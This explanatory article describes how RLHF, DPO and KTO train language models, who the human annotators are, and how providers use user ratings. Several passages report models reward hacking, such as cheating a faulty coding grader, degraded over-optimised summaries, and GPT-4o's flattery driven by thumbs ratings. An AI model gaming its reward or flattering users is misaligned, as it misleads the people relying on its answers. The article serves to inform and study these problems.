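# Reinforcement learning from human feedback: can users shape the feedback that trains deployed models?

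## How does human feedback train a language model?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce answers that score highly on a measure learned from human judgements. A language model is a program that predicts text, and its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The method became widely known in late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and said it had trained the chatbot with RLHF. It suits qualities that people can recognise but not define, such as clarity or a fitting tone, because most people can still pick the better of two answers.

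The feedback comes mostly from annotators, whom a company pays to judge or write answers under its guidelines. End users, who use the finished product for their own purposes, have contributed much less.

RLHF is now one stage of a longer training process. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) lists it alongside supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to answer prompts, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks a mathematical result or runs a piece of code. Human preferences are used mainly for tasks where no such check exists.

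### From raw text to a pair of answers

A language model that has only been pretrained does not reliably answer questions. Pretraining teaches it to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a vast body of text, so it continues whatever text it is given. If someone types "My bread came out dense. Why?", it might respond with three more baking questions. In a real example from Lambert, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" and continued with George W. Bush, then executive orders, a gambling law and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, which had also gone through the later training stages, gave the name and the dates of Bush's two terms, then stopped.

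The first step is supervised fine-tuning, in which annotators write good answers to a set of prompts and the model trains on predicting those answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, with about 40 contractors and about 13,000 prompts.

The fine-tuned model picks its words partly at random, so it can give two different answers to the bread question. Answer A explains that the dough probably needed longer to rise and describes how to test it with a finger. Answer B says that many things affect bread and that baking takes practice. An annotator reads both and chooses A. This is called a preference comparison, and it takes less work than writing an example answer. For about 33,000 prompts, OpenAI's contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time, which yielded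 6 to 36 pairs per prompt.

As Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a comparison shows only that the winning answer is better than the alternative on the screen, and both may be wrong.

### Turning choices into scores

Annotators cannot read every answer that a model produces during training, which may run to millions. A reward model stands in for them. It is usually a copy of the fine-tuned model with its last layer replaced, so that it takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number. The link between that number and the annotators' choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, then

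P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in scores. If the reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.2, the difference is 1 and the function gives 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73. This means the model predicts that an annotator would choose A about 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 also give 73%, because only the difference matters, so a score has no meaning as an absolute grade.

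Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the annotator's choice. If the annotator chose A, the loss is 0.31 and the weights change little, whereas a choice of B would give a loss of 1.31 and a larger correction.

The resulting reward model predicts human preferences only roughly. Ouyang and colleagues found that their annotators agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Reward models predicted the choices of annotators in their training group with 72% accuracy, and those of annotators outside it with just under 70%. That is respectable given how often the annotators disagreed, but it leaves plenty of error for the next stage of training to exploit.

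### Reinforcement learning and the drift penalty

In the last stage the model receives a fresh prompt and writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. No human judges anything here. OpenAI used 31,000 prompts at this stage without a single new label. The model does not simply chase the score, however. It maximises

expected reward − β × drift from the starting model

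Drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over answers the new model writes, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each answer has become than under the starting model. The starting model is normally the fine-tuned one, and the developer chooses β. If β is 0.1 and training makes answer A 20 times as probable as before, the logarithm is about 3 and the penalty is about 0.3, which reduces A's reward from 1.2 to 0.9. The penalty can be much larger for a string of nonsense that the reward model happens to score at 3.0. If the starting model would almost never write it, and training has made it a million billion times more probable, the penalty is about 3.5 and its reward falls below zero.

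A small β can also turn a moderate preference among annotators into a near-certainty in the trained model's answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) sets out the known solution to this objective, in which the best model multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose A and B were the only possible answers and equally likely before training. With β = 1, the trained model would give A 73% of the time, just as often as annotators prefer it. With β = 0.1, it would give A more than 99.99% of the time.

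If the penalty is missing or too small, the usual problem is reward hacking, where the measured reward rises without the improvement it is meant to measure. The reward model learned from a limited set of answers, so it makes mistakes, and strong optimisation exploits them. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, a 2026 paper on training with rewards that a model supplies for itself, one training method made a small model more repetitive and left stray symbols in the middle of its short stories. In the summarisation experiments in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), optimising against the reward model improved the summaries at first, but further optimisation made them worse, until the reward model's scores ran opposite to people's preferences.

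Nearly all RLHF uses the penalty, but how much it helps is not settled. Rafailov and colleagues give the standard argument for it, which is that it keeps the model to the kinds of answer the reward model scores accurately and stops it from collapsing into one high-scoring reply. But *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which used a second, fixed reward model in place of human judges, found that the penalty brought no measurable gain in true quality at any given amount of drift. This suggests that the penalty limits how far the model drifts but does not make the changes themselves any better. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports something similar for a coding task with a faulty grader. Without the penalty, the model cheated the grader about half the time. A stronger penalty suppressed the cheating, but accuracy stayed within three points of the untrained model's.

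*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes an alternative to the penalty that steers training towards regions where the reward model is more accurate. It beat the penalty in several experiments. Some developers have dropped the penalty altogether, including those of the recent GLM-5 and Kimi models, which Lambert names in *Lecture 10*. Their training relies on rewards that a program can verify, unlike rewards based on people's opinions. Lambert considers verifiable rewards much harder to over-optimise.

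### Training without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, removes the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning loop. It works by running the solution above backwards. If the best model follows from the rewards, then the rewards follow from the best model, and one can read an answer's implied score off the probabilities:

implied score = β × log(probability under the new model / probability under the starting model)

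The exact expression has one more term, which depends only on the prompt. That term cancels because Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. The implied scores can therefore go directly into the Bradley–Terry formula, and training can adjust the language model itself until it predicts the annotators' choices. For the bread question, this raises the probability of A relative to B, most strongly when the model ranks B above A.

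DPO is simpler than the older method and takes less compute, and in tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters it did at least as well. But it is still prone to reward hacking. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that under DPO and similar methods, quality also rises and then falls as the model drifts from its starting point.

DPO still needs pairs of answers, but a user who clicks a thumbs-up has judged only one. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, which needs only a label of "good" or "bad" for each answer. The method uses much the same implied score as DPO, but compares it with a reference point, an estimate of how far the model has drifted in general. Training pushes the scores of good answers above that point and the scores of bad answers below it. A logistic curve flattens the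 effect at both ends, so an example that conflicts strongly with the rest of what the model has learned has little influence. This limits the harm from mistaken clicks, but it also weakens correct feedback when the model is badly wrong.

Even with such limited data, KTO matched or beat DPO on models from 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. It also coped with unbalanced labels, which matters if users complain more readily than they praise, or the reverse. On a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, KTO still outperformed DPO after the researchers discarded 90% of the good examples and counted each remaining one about 13 times as heavily as a bad one. On a Mistral model, KTO trained on only one answer per prompt won 63% of comparisons with reference answers, against 60% for DPO, though the three-point gap is within the margin of error.

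These experiments do not fully settle whether thumbs-up data is good enough. Ethayarajh and colleagues made their labels mostly by splitting existing comparisons, labeling the preferred response good and the other bad. Real clicks come only from users who choose to click, and nobody records their reasons.

### Several rewards in one number

Developers usually want a model's answers to be helpful, true and harmless, but these aims can conflict. Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness to the user during training, then asked annotators to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation, and they acknowledged the tension.

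One way to handle several aims is to give each its own reward model and add up the scores:

total reward = w₁ × reward₁ + w₂ × reward₂ + …

The developer picks the weights w. Suppose a second reward model predicts whether users will react warmly, and it gives the vague but encouraging answer B a score of 0.9 and answer A only 0.1. With a weight of 0.8 on annotator preference and 0.2 on user warmth, A wins by 0.98 to 0.34. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, B wins by 0.62 to 0.54, although no human judgement has changed. The spread of the scores also matters, since a reward that ranges from −10 to 10 will dominate one that ranges from −1 to 1 at the same nominal weight. So knowing that a company "uses" some kind of feedback in training tells us little unless we also know how much that feedback counts.

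### Weights, adapters and notes

All the methods described so far change the model's weights, and a company normally serves the same weights to everyone. If a thousand complaints about long answers lead to retraining, answers also become shorter for people who liked long ones. The change reaches users when the company releases the new version, which may be months after the complaints.

An adapter is a small set of added weights that changes a model's behaviour while the base model stays fixed. A company can load one adapter for a law firm, another for a school, or none. Training an adapter can use the same feedback and formulas as training all the model's weights. Ethayarajh and colleagues used KTO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model twice, once adjusting all the weights and once using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common type of adapter. The two versions scored 60.2 and 60.0 respectively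 on a test of school mathematics, and the adapter version scored slightly higher on a test of general chat.

Stored notes and instructions do not train the model. When a chatbot "remembers" that a user is vegetarian, the product has typically saved a line of text and added it to the model's input along with the next question. A system prompt works the same way. It is a block of instructions, usually hidden from the user, that the model reads before the conversation. In Lambert's example, the system prompt tells the model to answer in the style of a pirate. Deleting that line ends the pirate style because the model's weights never changed. To the user, the effect of stored text can look just like learning, which is probably the main reason people overestimate what their corrections do to the model itself.

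### Where a user could come in

Most of InstructGPT's prompts came from customers of OpenAI's Playground, a web page for trying out models, where a recurring notice told them that their data might train future models. But the contractors judged the model's responses, and they had to infer what the person who wrote each prompt wanted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the contractors' inferences could differ from what users intended.

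Companies have since begun to ask users directly for feedback. ChatGPT has shown some users two answers and asked them to choose between them, as annotators do. Lambert notes that companies may train on these choices or only use them to evaluate models. A company can also learn from users without asking them anything by running an A/B test, which randomly gives each user one of two versions and compares the results.

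Users' judgement could enter at several of these points. Users could write the example answers or make the comparisons in place of annotators. The company could use their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in KTO, or train a separate reward model on their reactions and decide how much weight to give it. Users might also have a say in the guidelines, or in which version of a model the company releases. Their preferences could also be stored in an adapter or a saved note, without changing the model for everyone else.

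## Who gives the feedback, if not the users?

Most annotators are contractors. AI companies usually find them through intermediaries that recruit the workers and manage the projects. Companies seldom publish the details. OpenAI's account of InstructGPT is old but still one of the fullest, and leaked documents from 2026 show some of what has changed since.

### Hiring and instruction

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work, and Scale AI, which supplies labelled data to AI developers. Ouyang and colleagues describe a four-part screening process. Candidates flagged sensitive text, meaning anything likely to provoke strong negative feelings, and ranked several model answers to the same prompt. OpenAI's researchers did both tasks too and measured how often each candidate agreed with them. Candidates also answered delicate prompts, and the researchers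 graded their answers from 1 to 7. Finally, candidates named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI asked this because it wanted a team alert to the concerns of different groups but could not legally hire people by demographic category.

The cut-offs were about 75% agreement with the researchers and a grade of 6 out of 7 for the written answers, though the final choice was partly subjective. Applicants who disagreed with OpenAI's researchers too often were unlikely to be hired, so the company's idea of a good answer influenced who would label the training data.

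The selected annotators received training, detailed instructions for each task, and access to a chat room where researchers settled difficult cases. The instructions for the final evaluations asked for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless, and gave examples of each. For example, if a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the model should reject the premise rather than reply "It's not totally clear." Annotators could rank a more helpful answer above a more truthful or harmless one only if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes matter such as medical advice or a loan application. In borderline cases, they had to imagine being the user and ask which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

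### Rating, ranking and rewriting

The rating screen showed the annotator the prompt beside one answer at a time. The annotator gave each answer an overall grade from 1 to 7 and a series of yes-or-no labels, such as whether it failed to follow the instruction, gave harmful advice or expressed a moral judgement. The annotator then ranked the answers from best to worst, and was encouraged to mark ties where two were about equally good. OpenAI trained the reward model on these rankings and used the grades and labels to help evaluate the trained models.

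In some annotation projects, contractors correct a flawed answer from the model instead of writing one from scratch. The corrected answer can serve as an example for the model to imitate, and the original and corrected versions form a preference comparison.

This work is harder to check than most because there is often no correct answer, so the usual substitute is to measure how often annotators agree. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired a second group of contractors from the same suppliers, but did not give them the screening test or use their judgements for training. They agreed with one another 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the group that produced the training data. Screening therefore did not obviously make annotators more consistent, although the two groups may not have judged equally difficult answers. Carelessness is probably not the main cause of disagreement, since even the researchers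 in OpenAI's earlier summarisation project agreed with each other only about 73% of the time.

A rough calculation shows what 73% agreement means for the training data. Suppose that for each pair of answers there is one that most annotators would choose, and that each annotator independently picks it with probability p. Two annotators agree if both pick it or both miss it, so

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.73

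which gives p of about 0.84. Under these assumptions, roughly one comparison in six goes against the majority view. Asking three people and taking the more popular choice would match the majority about 93% of the time, at three times the price. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor label most comparisons.

The assumptions are too simple. Some pairs are easy to rank and others nearly impossible, and annotators may disagree because they want different things rather than because one of them made a mistake. Collecting more votes reduces the effect of mistakes but does not resolve a conflict of values. Ouyang and colleagues accept that the average preference may be the wrong target when a text mainly affects a minority.

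### The people behind InstructGPT

OpenAI sent its contractors a voluntary, anonymous survey, and 19 replied. About 22% gave their nationality as Filipino, 22% as Bangladeshi and 17% as American, with the rest spread over seven other countries. Seventeen had a university degree, including seven with a master's, and none had a doctorate. Nearly three-quarters were under 35. Seventeen agreed that the pay was fair. Fewer than half the team replied, so these figures give only a rough picture. But Ouyang and colleagues say the team did not represent everyone who would use the models or be affected by them.

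Whether this matters depends on how much people's preferences vary. The second group of contractors preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, the model it was built from, at about the same rate as the group whose judgements had trained it, which suggests that the model had not just learned the quirks of 40 people. But both groups came from the same suppliers and did the same sort of paid work, so the result is weak evidence of what a nurse or a schoolchild using the product at home would prefer.

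### Users wrote most of the questions

The figures from Ouyang and colleagues show how customers and contractors divided the work at each stage of InstructGPT's training:

| Stage of training | Prompts written by contractors | Prompts written by customers | Source of the answers or judgements |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | Contractors wrote the answers |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | Contractors ranked the answers |
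| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | The reward model scored the answers |

Contractors wrote most of the prompts for the first stage because OpenAI needed direct instructions to start with, and customers had rarely sent GPT-3 any. The contractors based some of these prompts on the uses that people had described when applying to the waiting list for OpenAI's models. Customers supplied 80% of the prompts for the second stage and all of them for the third.

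Prompts determine what a model practises. OpenAI also trained GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of standard research tasks, and its annotators preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the resulting models nearly four times out of five. InstructGPT was trained with reinforcement learning, but a version with only supervised fine-tuning still beat both models in about 70% of comparisons or slightly more. One likely reason is that research collections tend to contain tasks that a program can easily mark, such as classification and question answering. Those two made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

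Still, a prompt shows what someone wants help with but very little about what would satisfy them. Many of OpenAI's customers were also building products for other people, whose interests might differ from the customers' own. Ouyang and colleagues give the example of a customer who wants a model that keeps people on a platform for as long as possible. The customers were also an odd sample, since the waiting list started with OpenAI's employees and grew from there.

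### Project Lily

By 2026 contractors were judging real conversations on a much larger scale. In September, the news site 404 Media published leaked documents and an interview about an OpenAI programme called Project Lily. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that hundreds of contractors were reading ChatGPT users' prompts, sometimes with the whole conversation, and rating and critiquing the replies. Their work was meant to make ChatGPT less sycophantic (less inclined to tell users what they want to hear) and to stop it from presenting itself as human.

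The contractors did not see usernames, but they could see a summary of the user's "memories" above the prompt, which sometimes showed what the person had used ChatGPT for before and where they might live, according to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI first runs a filter to remove personal information, but it warns in its documentation that the filter can miss uncommon identifiers, and it acknowledged to 404 Media that sensitive details can get through. One person who worked with the prompts did not think users had any idea that a contractor might be reading them. When 404 Media asked where OpenAI tells users this, the company did not answer, but after publication it pointed to a help page.

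Constantin argues that European law leaves OpenAI little discretion here. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that whoever collects personal data must tell people before passing it on, even if the recipient could not identify them.

Other companies besides OpenAI use human reviewers. Anthropic confirmed that it does so for users who have turned on the relevant setting, and Google notifies Gemini users that people review some saved chats. Meta told Fortune (2025) that it limits the personal information its contractors see, but that those working to personalise its AI may see some.

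Project Lily gives annotators far more context than InstructGPT did. A reply that looks curt by itself may be appropriate after ten earlier messages, and a note about the user's past requests can show whether they are a beginner. But sharing this context reduces the user's privacy. The trade-off is hard to avoid, because the details that best explain what someone wanted, such as their job, their health or a quarrel with their sister, are often the ones they would least like a stranger to read.

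### Contractors who let AI do the work

A week later, *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) covered OpenAI's contractors more widely. Three contractors described projects that can involve more than ten thousand people, according to an internal document. Two said that contractors had been fired for using AI. A contractor who admitted using AI shared an apparent termination letter that cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. The article does not establish that any of these people worked on Project Lily.

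Some contractors check for this by reviewing others' work for repetitive wording, telltale punctuation and suspiciously fast completion. They must not use AI-detection software, which the guidelines call unreliable, or any AI of their own, including Grammarly. They also must not tell a suspect what raised suspicion, in case that helps the person hide it next time. Mercor, a company that employed two of the contractors, said its contracts forbid the use of language models and that it removes anyone it catches using them.

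Another contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, told Cox that they either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. They doubted that this made much difference because so many other people were rating answers, and they may have been right. If honest annotators prefer answer A to answer B 73% of the time, and 5% of the workforce always picks the answer an honest annotator would reject, A's share falls only to about 71%. The damage would be greater if the saboteurs were concentrated in one specialised topic, where each comparison has more influence.

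Covert use of AI may be the more serious problem, because the errors it introduces are unlikely to be random. If many contractors paste their tasks into the same chatbot, they will tend to make similar errors. Agreement between annotators would then go up, and the company would take the chatbot's answers for independent human opinion.

### Specialists, rubrics and AI judges

AI companies also openly use language models in place of annotators. A model receives the prompt, two answers and a set of instructions, and chooses the better answer. The company then trains on that choice as it would on any other preference comparison. Anthropic published an early version, Constitutional AI, in 2022. In it, a model replaced annotators in judging harmlessness, using a list of written principles, while people continued to judge helpfulness.

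An AI judge is cheap and fast, and the company can test it on answers that trusted people have already rated. But it makes the same mistake every time. When different people make different mistakes, their errors partly cancel out, whereas a judge that always prefers longer answers keeps rewarding the trained model for padding its answers.

People still take part in the process, but increasingly as experts. OpenAI generally told InstructGPT's contractors to skip prompts they lacked the knowledge to judge. That was sensible, but it meant the hardest professional questions received the least feedback. Mercor now says it hires contractors for their "expertise and judgement". Such people are expensive, and a company gets more out of them by having them write down how to judge an answer than by having them judge answers one by one.

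This usually takes the form of a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached. For the question about dense bread, a baker might give 5 points for saying that the dough probably needed longer to rise, 3 for describing a way to test the dough, and 2 for mentioning the type of flour. An AI judge then checks each answer against each criterion separately. The answer that explained rising times and the finger test would get 8 out of 10, and the vague, encouraging one would get 0. Reinforcement learning can use these scores directly, without a reward model trained on comparisons.

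InstructGPT's yes-or-no labels were a forerunner of this, except that the same labels applied to every prompt and a person filled them in. Rubrics let anyone read the standard and dispute it. They are also prone to reward hacking. An answer that listed every known cause of dense bread would be tedious to read but would still earn all 10 points, unless the baker had thought to deduct points for such lists. And a rubric moves the judgement one step further from the user, since its author may decide what a good answer contains before any answer exists.

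### What annotators know and what users know

The best argument for annotators is that they can check things. Someone who asks a chatbot about a drug interaction usually doesn't know the answer, and may well prefer a fluent wrong answer to a clumsy correct one. An annotator is paid to look it up. There is some evidence that this helps. On tasks where the answer should use only the text supplied, such as summarising an article, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. Annotators are in a good position to catch this kind of error because they have the source in front of them. But they also have their own tastes and, like users, can favour an answer because it is agreeable.

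Safety gives companies another reason to rely on paid annotators. A user who asks for something harmful and gets it will probably be pleased, so user satisfaction alone would reward the model for complying. Paid annotators can create the same problem if they are told to put helpfulness to the user first, as OpenAI told them to do during InstructGPT's training. When a prompt told the resulting model to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size. But a company can change its annotators' instructions and collect new judgements. It can also ask annotators to explain a choice, or dismiss them, neither of which works well with millions of anonymous users.

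But annotators often do not know what the answer was for. InstructGPT's contractors marked about 8% of the prompts used to train the reward model as ambiguous, which counts only the cases they noticed. OpenAI at first asked them whether each answer was potentially harmful, then dropped the question because it required too much guessing about how someone would use the text. More context, as in Project Lily, reduces the guesswork without removing it. Contractors also never find out whether an answer worked, while the person who baked the bread will see whether the next loaf rises.

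The company's own preferences also shape the feedback. Ouyang and colleagues say they were training the model towards their own preferences as well as the contractors', since they wrote the guidelines and settled the difficult cases. InstructGPT became prone to hedging, which was probably unintended, and the researchers suspected this was partly because they had told annotators to reward humility about what is known. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed several factors, although the pumpkin would almost certainly be destroyed. A user who wanted a straight answer might have marked that reply down.

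It is hard to tell from InstructGPT's results how often the two would differ. Annotators preferred the largest version's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and they even preferred those of a version with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters. These are large improvements, and users very likely noticed them too. But the 85% figure measures how well the model met the annotators' standard, and only indirectly how well it served the customers who had written the prompts.

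## What happens today when a user rates an answer?

Suppose someone asks a chatbot why their bread came out dense, gets a vague answer about how many things affect bread, and clicks thumbs-down. The company stores the click, often with the whole conversation, and may ask for a category such as "inaccurate" or a written comment. The model doesn't change at that moment. The company can later use the rating in several ways, only some of which involve training.

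### From the click to the model

The simplest use of ratings is monitoring. If thumbs-downs on cooking questions double overnight, something has probably broken, and an engineer can look for the fault without training anything.

A company can also use ratings to choose between two versions of a model. Suppose an A/B test collects a million answers from each, and users give a thumbs-down to 10,000 from the old version and 9,000 from the new one. If users click independently, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 300, so something about the new version almost certainly caused the drop. But its answers may not be better. Longer answers that push the button off the screen would also reduce clicks. If the company releases the new version on this evidence, users' ratings will have changed which model everyone gets, even though no model trained on them.

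A thumbs-down can instead send the conversation to an annotator. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) describes reviewers who judge whether answers were poor, inaccurate or harmful and suggest better ones, which Google uses to improve its models. Trained teams also review the conversations that come with user feedback, though Google does not say how often a complaint leads to a rewritten answer. A complaint handled this way only flags the conversation for review. The reviewer might agree that the bread answer was vague, or might decide that the user was just annoyed about the loaf, and the model would learn from the reviewer's judgement.

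The most direct way to use a rating is to train on it, either by labelling the answer "bad" in a method such as KTO or by training a reward model on many ratings. Companies often don't make clear whether they do this. When a company says it may train on a conversation that a user has rated, it could mean that the model learns from the thumbs-down, or only that the text is added to the example conversations used for training.

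### What five providers' policies allow

The table compares personal accounts at five providers and notes how business accounts differ. Its entries come from OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, Google's notice, Meta's page on its training data, and GitHub's 2026 announcement about Copilot, its assistant for programmers.

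| Provider | Do personal chats train models by default? | How to opt out | Does a rating share the chat even after an opt-out? | How long the company keeps rated chats | Business accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Yes | Data controls or privacy portal | Yes, the whole conversation | Not stated | No training by default |
| Anthropic (Claude) | Yes, unless the user declines | Privacy settings | Yes, the whole conversation | Up to 5 years | No training by default, but ratings share the chat |
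| Google (Gemini) | Yes, while "Keep activity" is on | Turn off "Keep activity" | Yes, with the last 24 hours of chats | Up to 3 years | Terms may differ |
| Meta (Meta AI) | Yes | Right to object in the EU and UK | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| GitHub (Copilot) | Yes | Privacy settings | No | Not stated | Excluded |

At OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, a rating overrides the opt-out. If someone who has told OpenAI not to train on their chats clicks thumbs-down on the bread answer, OpenAI can train on the entire conversation, which might include an earlier message about a new diagnosis of coeliac disease. When a Google user has "Keep activity" off, giving feedback also sends Google their last 24 hours of chats, including uploaded files and material from connected apps. Anthropic keeps only the rated conversation, separates it from the user's ID, and says it does not combine it with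 the person's other chats.

The exception makes some sense, because a thumbs-down is hard to act on if nobody can see the answer. But a company could ask permission again when the user rates an answer, or collect only that answer and its question. GitHub makes no such exception. When a user opts out, it excludes their ratings from training along with their other interaction data.

Opting out and never rating an answer does not stop every use of a user's chats. Anthropic may use conversations flagged for safety review to train the models that enforce its rules. Google says its Gemini settings do not control whether it uses chats to create anonymised data for improving its services.

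Meta offers less control, and how much depends on where the user lives. Axios' *Meta's AI feasts on user data* (2024) reported that only people in Brazil and Europe could opt out of training. It also reported that anyone could delete their conversations with Meta AI, and that Meta said it would not use deleted content in future training. Facebook later extended its privacy policy to feedback that people give to Meta's AI (Naidu, 2025, *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*). When Meta introduced new terms in October 2026, people in the EU and UK could still object to certain uses of their data (Cole, 2026, *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object*).

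Businesses get better terms, but their employees can undo some of them. In the business version of *Is my data used for model training?*, Anthropic promises not to train on customers' chats by default, except for chats that someone rates. One employee's click can therefore make a conversation available for training when the employer assumed it was off limits. Owners of Team and Enterprise plans can prevent this by switching the rating buttons off. OpenAI offers a similar choice to customers who build on its models. Members of an organisation see a thumbs-down button in the Playground when the setting for sharing feedback is on. The largest customers can sometimes negotiate over storage as well. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic began to let enterprise customers keep prompts and responses from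 those models on their own servers.

### Anthropic's change of terms

Anthropic used to train on consumers' chats only if they had explicitly agreed. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) announced a change on 28 August. A pop-up asked existing users whether Anthropic could use their chats and coding sessions to improve Claude, and after 8 October they had to choose before they could continue using it. If they agreed, Anthropic would keep new and resumed chats for five years. If they declined, the 30-day limit would still apply to their chats, but Anthropic would keep their feedback for five years whichever they chose.

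Anthropic presented this change as giving users a choice. Open Terms Archive's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* describes it as a move from training only with permission to training unless the user disables the setting. Both accounts are accurate, but the second better indicates what is likely to happen, because many people leave default settings unchanged.

Anthropic has kept the training choice since then. Its *Updates to our Privacy Policy* lists a January 2026 revision about health data and a longer one in July 2026, which covered connected apps, identity checks and research studies. The July summary repeated that users can control whether their conversations help improve the models. ConductAtlas' tracking page, *Anthropic Privacy Policy*, records a further version effective from 10 September 2026 and still mentions the opt-out.

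### What the companies leave out

Finding this out takes some work. For *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), King, Klyman and colleagues collected 28 documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, mostly as they stood in May 2025. They started from each company's main privacy policy, followed the links, and opened an account with each chatbot to find notices the policy did not mention. Then they coded the text by hand, using a scheme based mainly on California's privacy law. OpenAI's practices alone were spread over six documents.

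King and colleagues concluded that all six companies appeared to train on consumers' chats by default but usually exempted business customers. The evidence was weaker for some companies. Amazon's written policies did not cover the matter, so the researchers relied on a notice in its chatbot. Other companies said only that they "may" train on chats, and the researchers assumed that these companies do so unless they rule it out. That assumption is reasonable for someone deciding what to type, but a company that reserves the right to train on chats may not actually do it.

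The documents contained even less information about user feedback. Only Anthropic and Google clearly said that they trained on it. The researchers marked the other four "not specified" because their documents either did not cover feedback or were ambiguous about it. OpenAI's current help page is more explicit, at least about the conversation attached to a rating.

None of the five providers in the table says how much weight user ratings get, although that weight can determine which answer training favors. A company could give users' ratings half the total weight, give them a hundredth, or use them only to find bugs, all under the same policy wording. The providers also don't explain on these pages whether a thumbs-up counts as much as a thumbs-down, how many ratings they discard, or how they treat people who rate constantly. Meta lists "human ratings" among the labels on its training data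 without saying whether the humans are users or annotators. GitHub says that training on data from Microsoft employees led programmers to accept more of Copilot's suggestions, but that data included code, edits and much else, so the result reveals little about the effect of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Companies may have good reasons to keep the details private, since disclosure could help rivals copy a successful method and help people manipulate the model. But the secrecy also means that users cannot tell whether rating answers is worth their time. In one of the few public disclosures, OpenAI said in 2025 that a reward based partly on thumbs ratings had contributed to excessive flattery in GPT-4o. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) cites this episode.

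### How people understand the buttons

Frik and colleagues worked with the online marketplace eBay to study how well feedback tools serve their users. They inspected 40 products with generative AI features, 32 of which asked for feedback. Then 24 eBay staff, including designers, engineers and lawyers, each assessed three tools from a set of 12 on criteria such as how easy they were to find and understand.

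Many faults were mundane. Some products hid the buttons until the user hovered over an answer or held a finger on it. Others accepted feedback on their website but not on a phone. Forms offered categories such as "being lazy" and "overactive refusal", which mean little to anyone but developers. Several products had no obvious place to report bias or harm. Nearly all asked for complaints, but fewer asked what had gone well, or asked in as much detail, so companies learn more about what to fix than what to keep.

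The researchers also found that forms explaining what would happen to feedback usually did so too late, after the user had clicked the thumb. Some products had already sent the vote by then. Most products didn't show who would see the feedback, what data would go with it, or whether it would train the model for everyone or only adjust the product for that person. Someone who just wants shorter answers may click thumbs-down for weeks when a custom instruction would have worked.

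The team's own prototype had thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons next to the AI's output, plus an optional form with eight ready-made complaints and a comment box. Users had about six seconds to undo a submission. Thirteen eBay buyers and sellers tried the tool in hour-long video interviews. Each imagined a problem, such as a biased or inaccurate response, and thought aloud while showing how they would report it.

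Every participant noticed the thumbs when they were below the output, and most liked having ready-made complaints to choose from. They generally preferred thumbs to the alternatives, including a five-star scale that one participant thought had "too many shades of gray". But many overlooked the link for withdrawing feedback, and most doubted that they could select more than one complaint or assumed they could not. The category "unsafe" made people think of physical danger, not harassment. Only two participants mentioned that the form might also send information they had not entered, such as their location or purchase history.

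Two of the findings are especially relevant to training. Some people with a serious problem to report, such as harmful content, didn't use the thumbs because they saw them as a simple vote, and looked for a "report" option or customer support instead. A collection of thumbs-downs may therefore contain few of the worst failures. Participants also disagreed about whether they were rating the text in front of them or the whole feature. If a user dislikes having an AI shopping assistant at all, a database may record that as a fault in a good answer, and a reward model trained on that data can't distinguish the two complaints.

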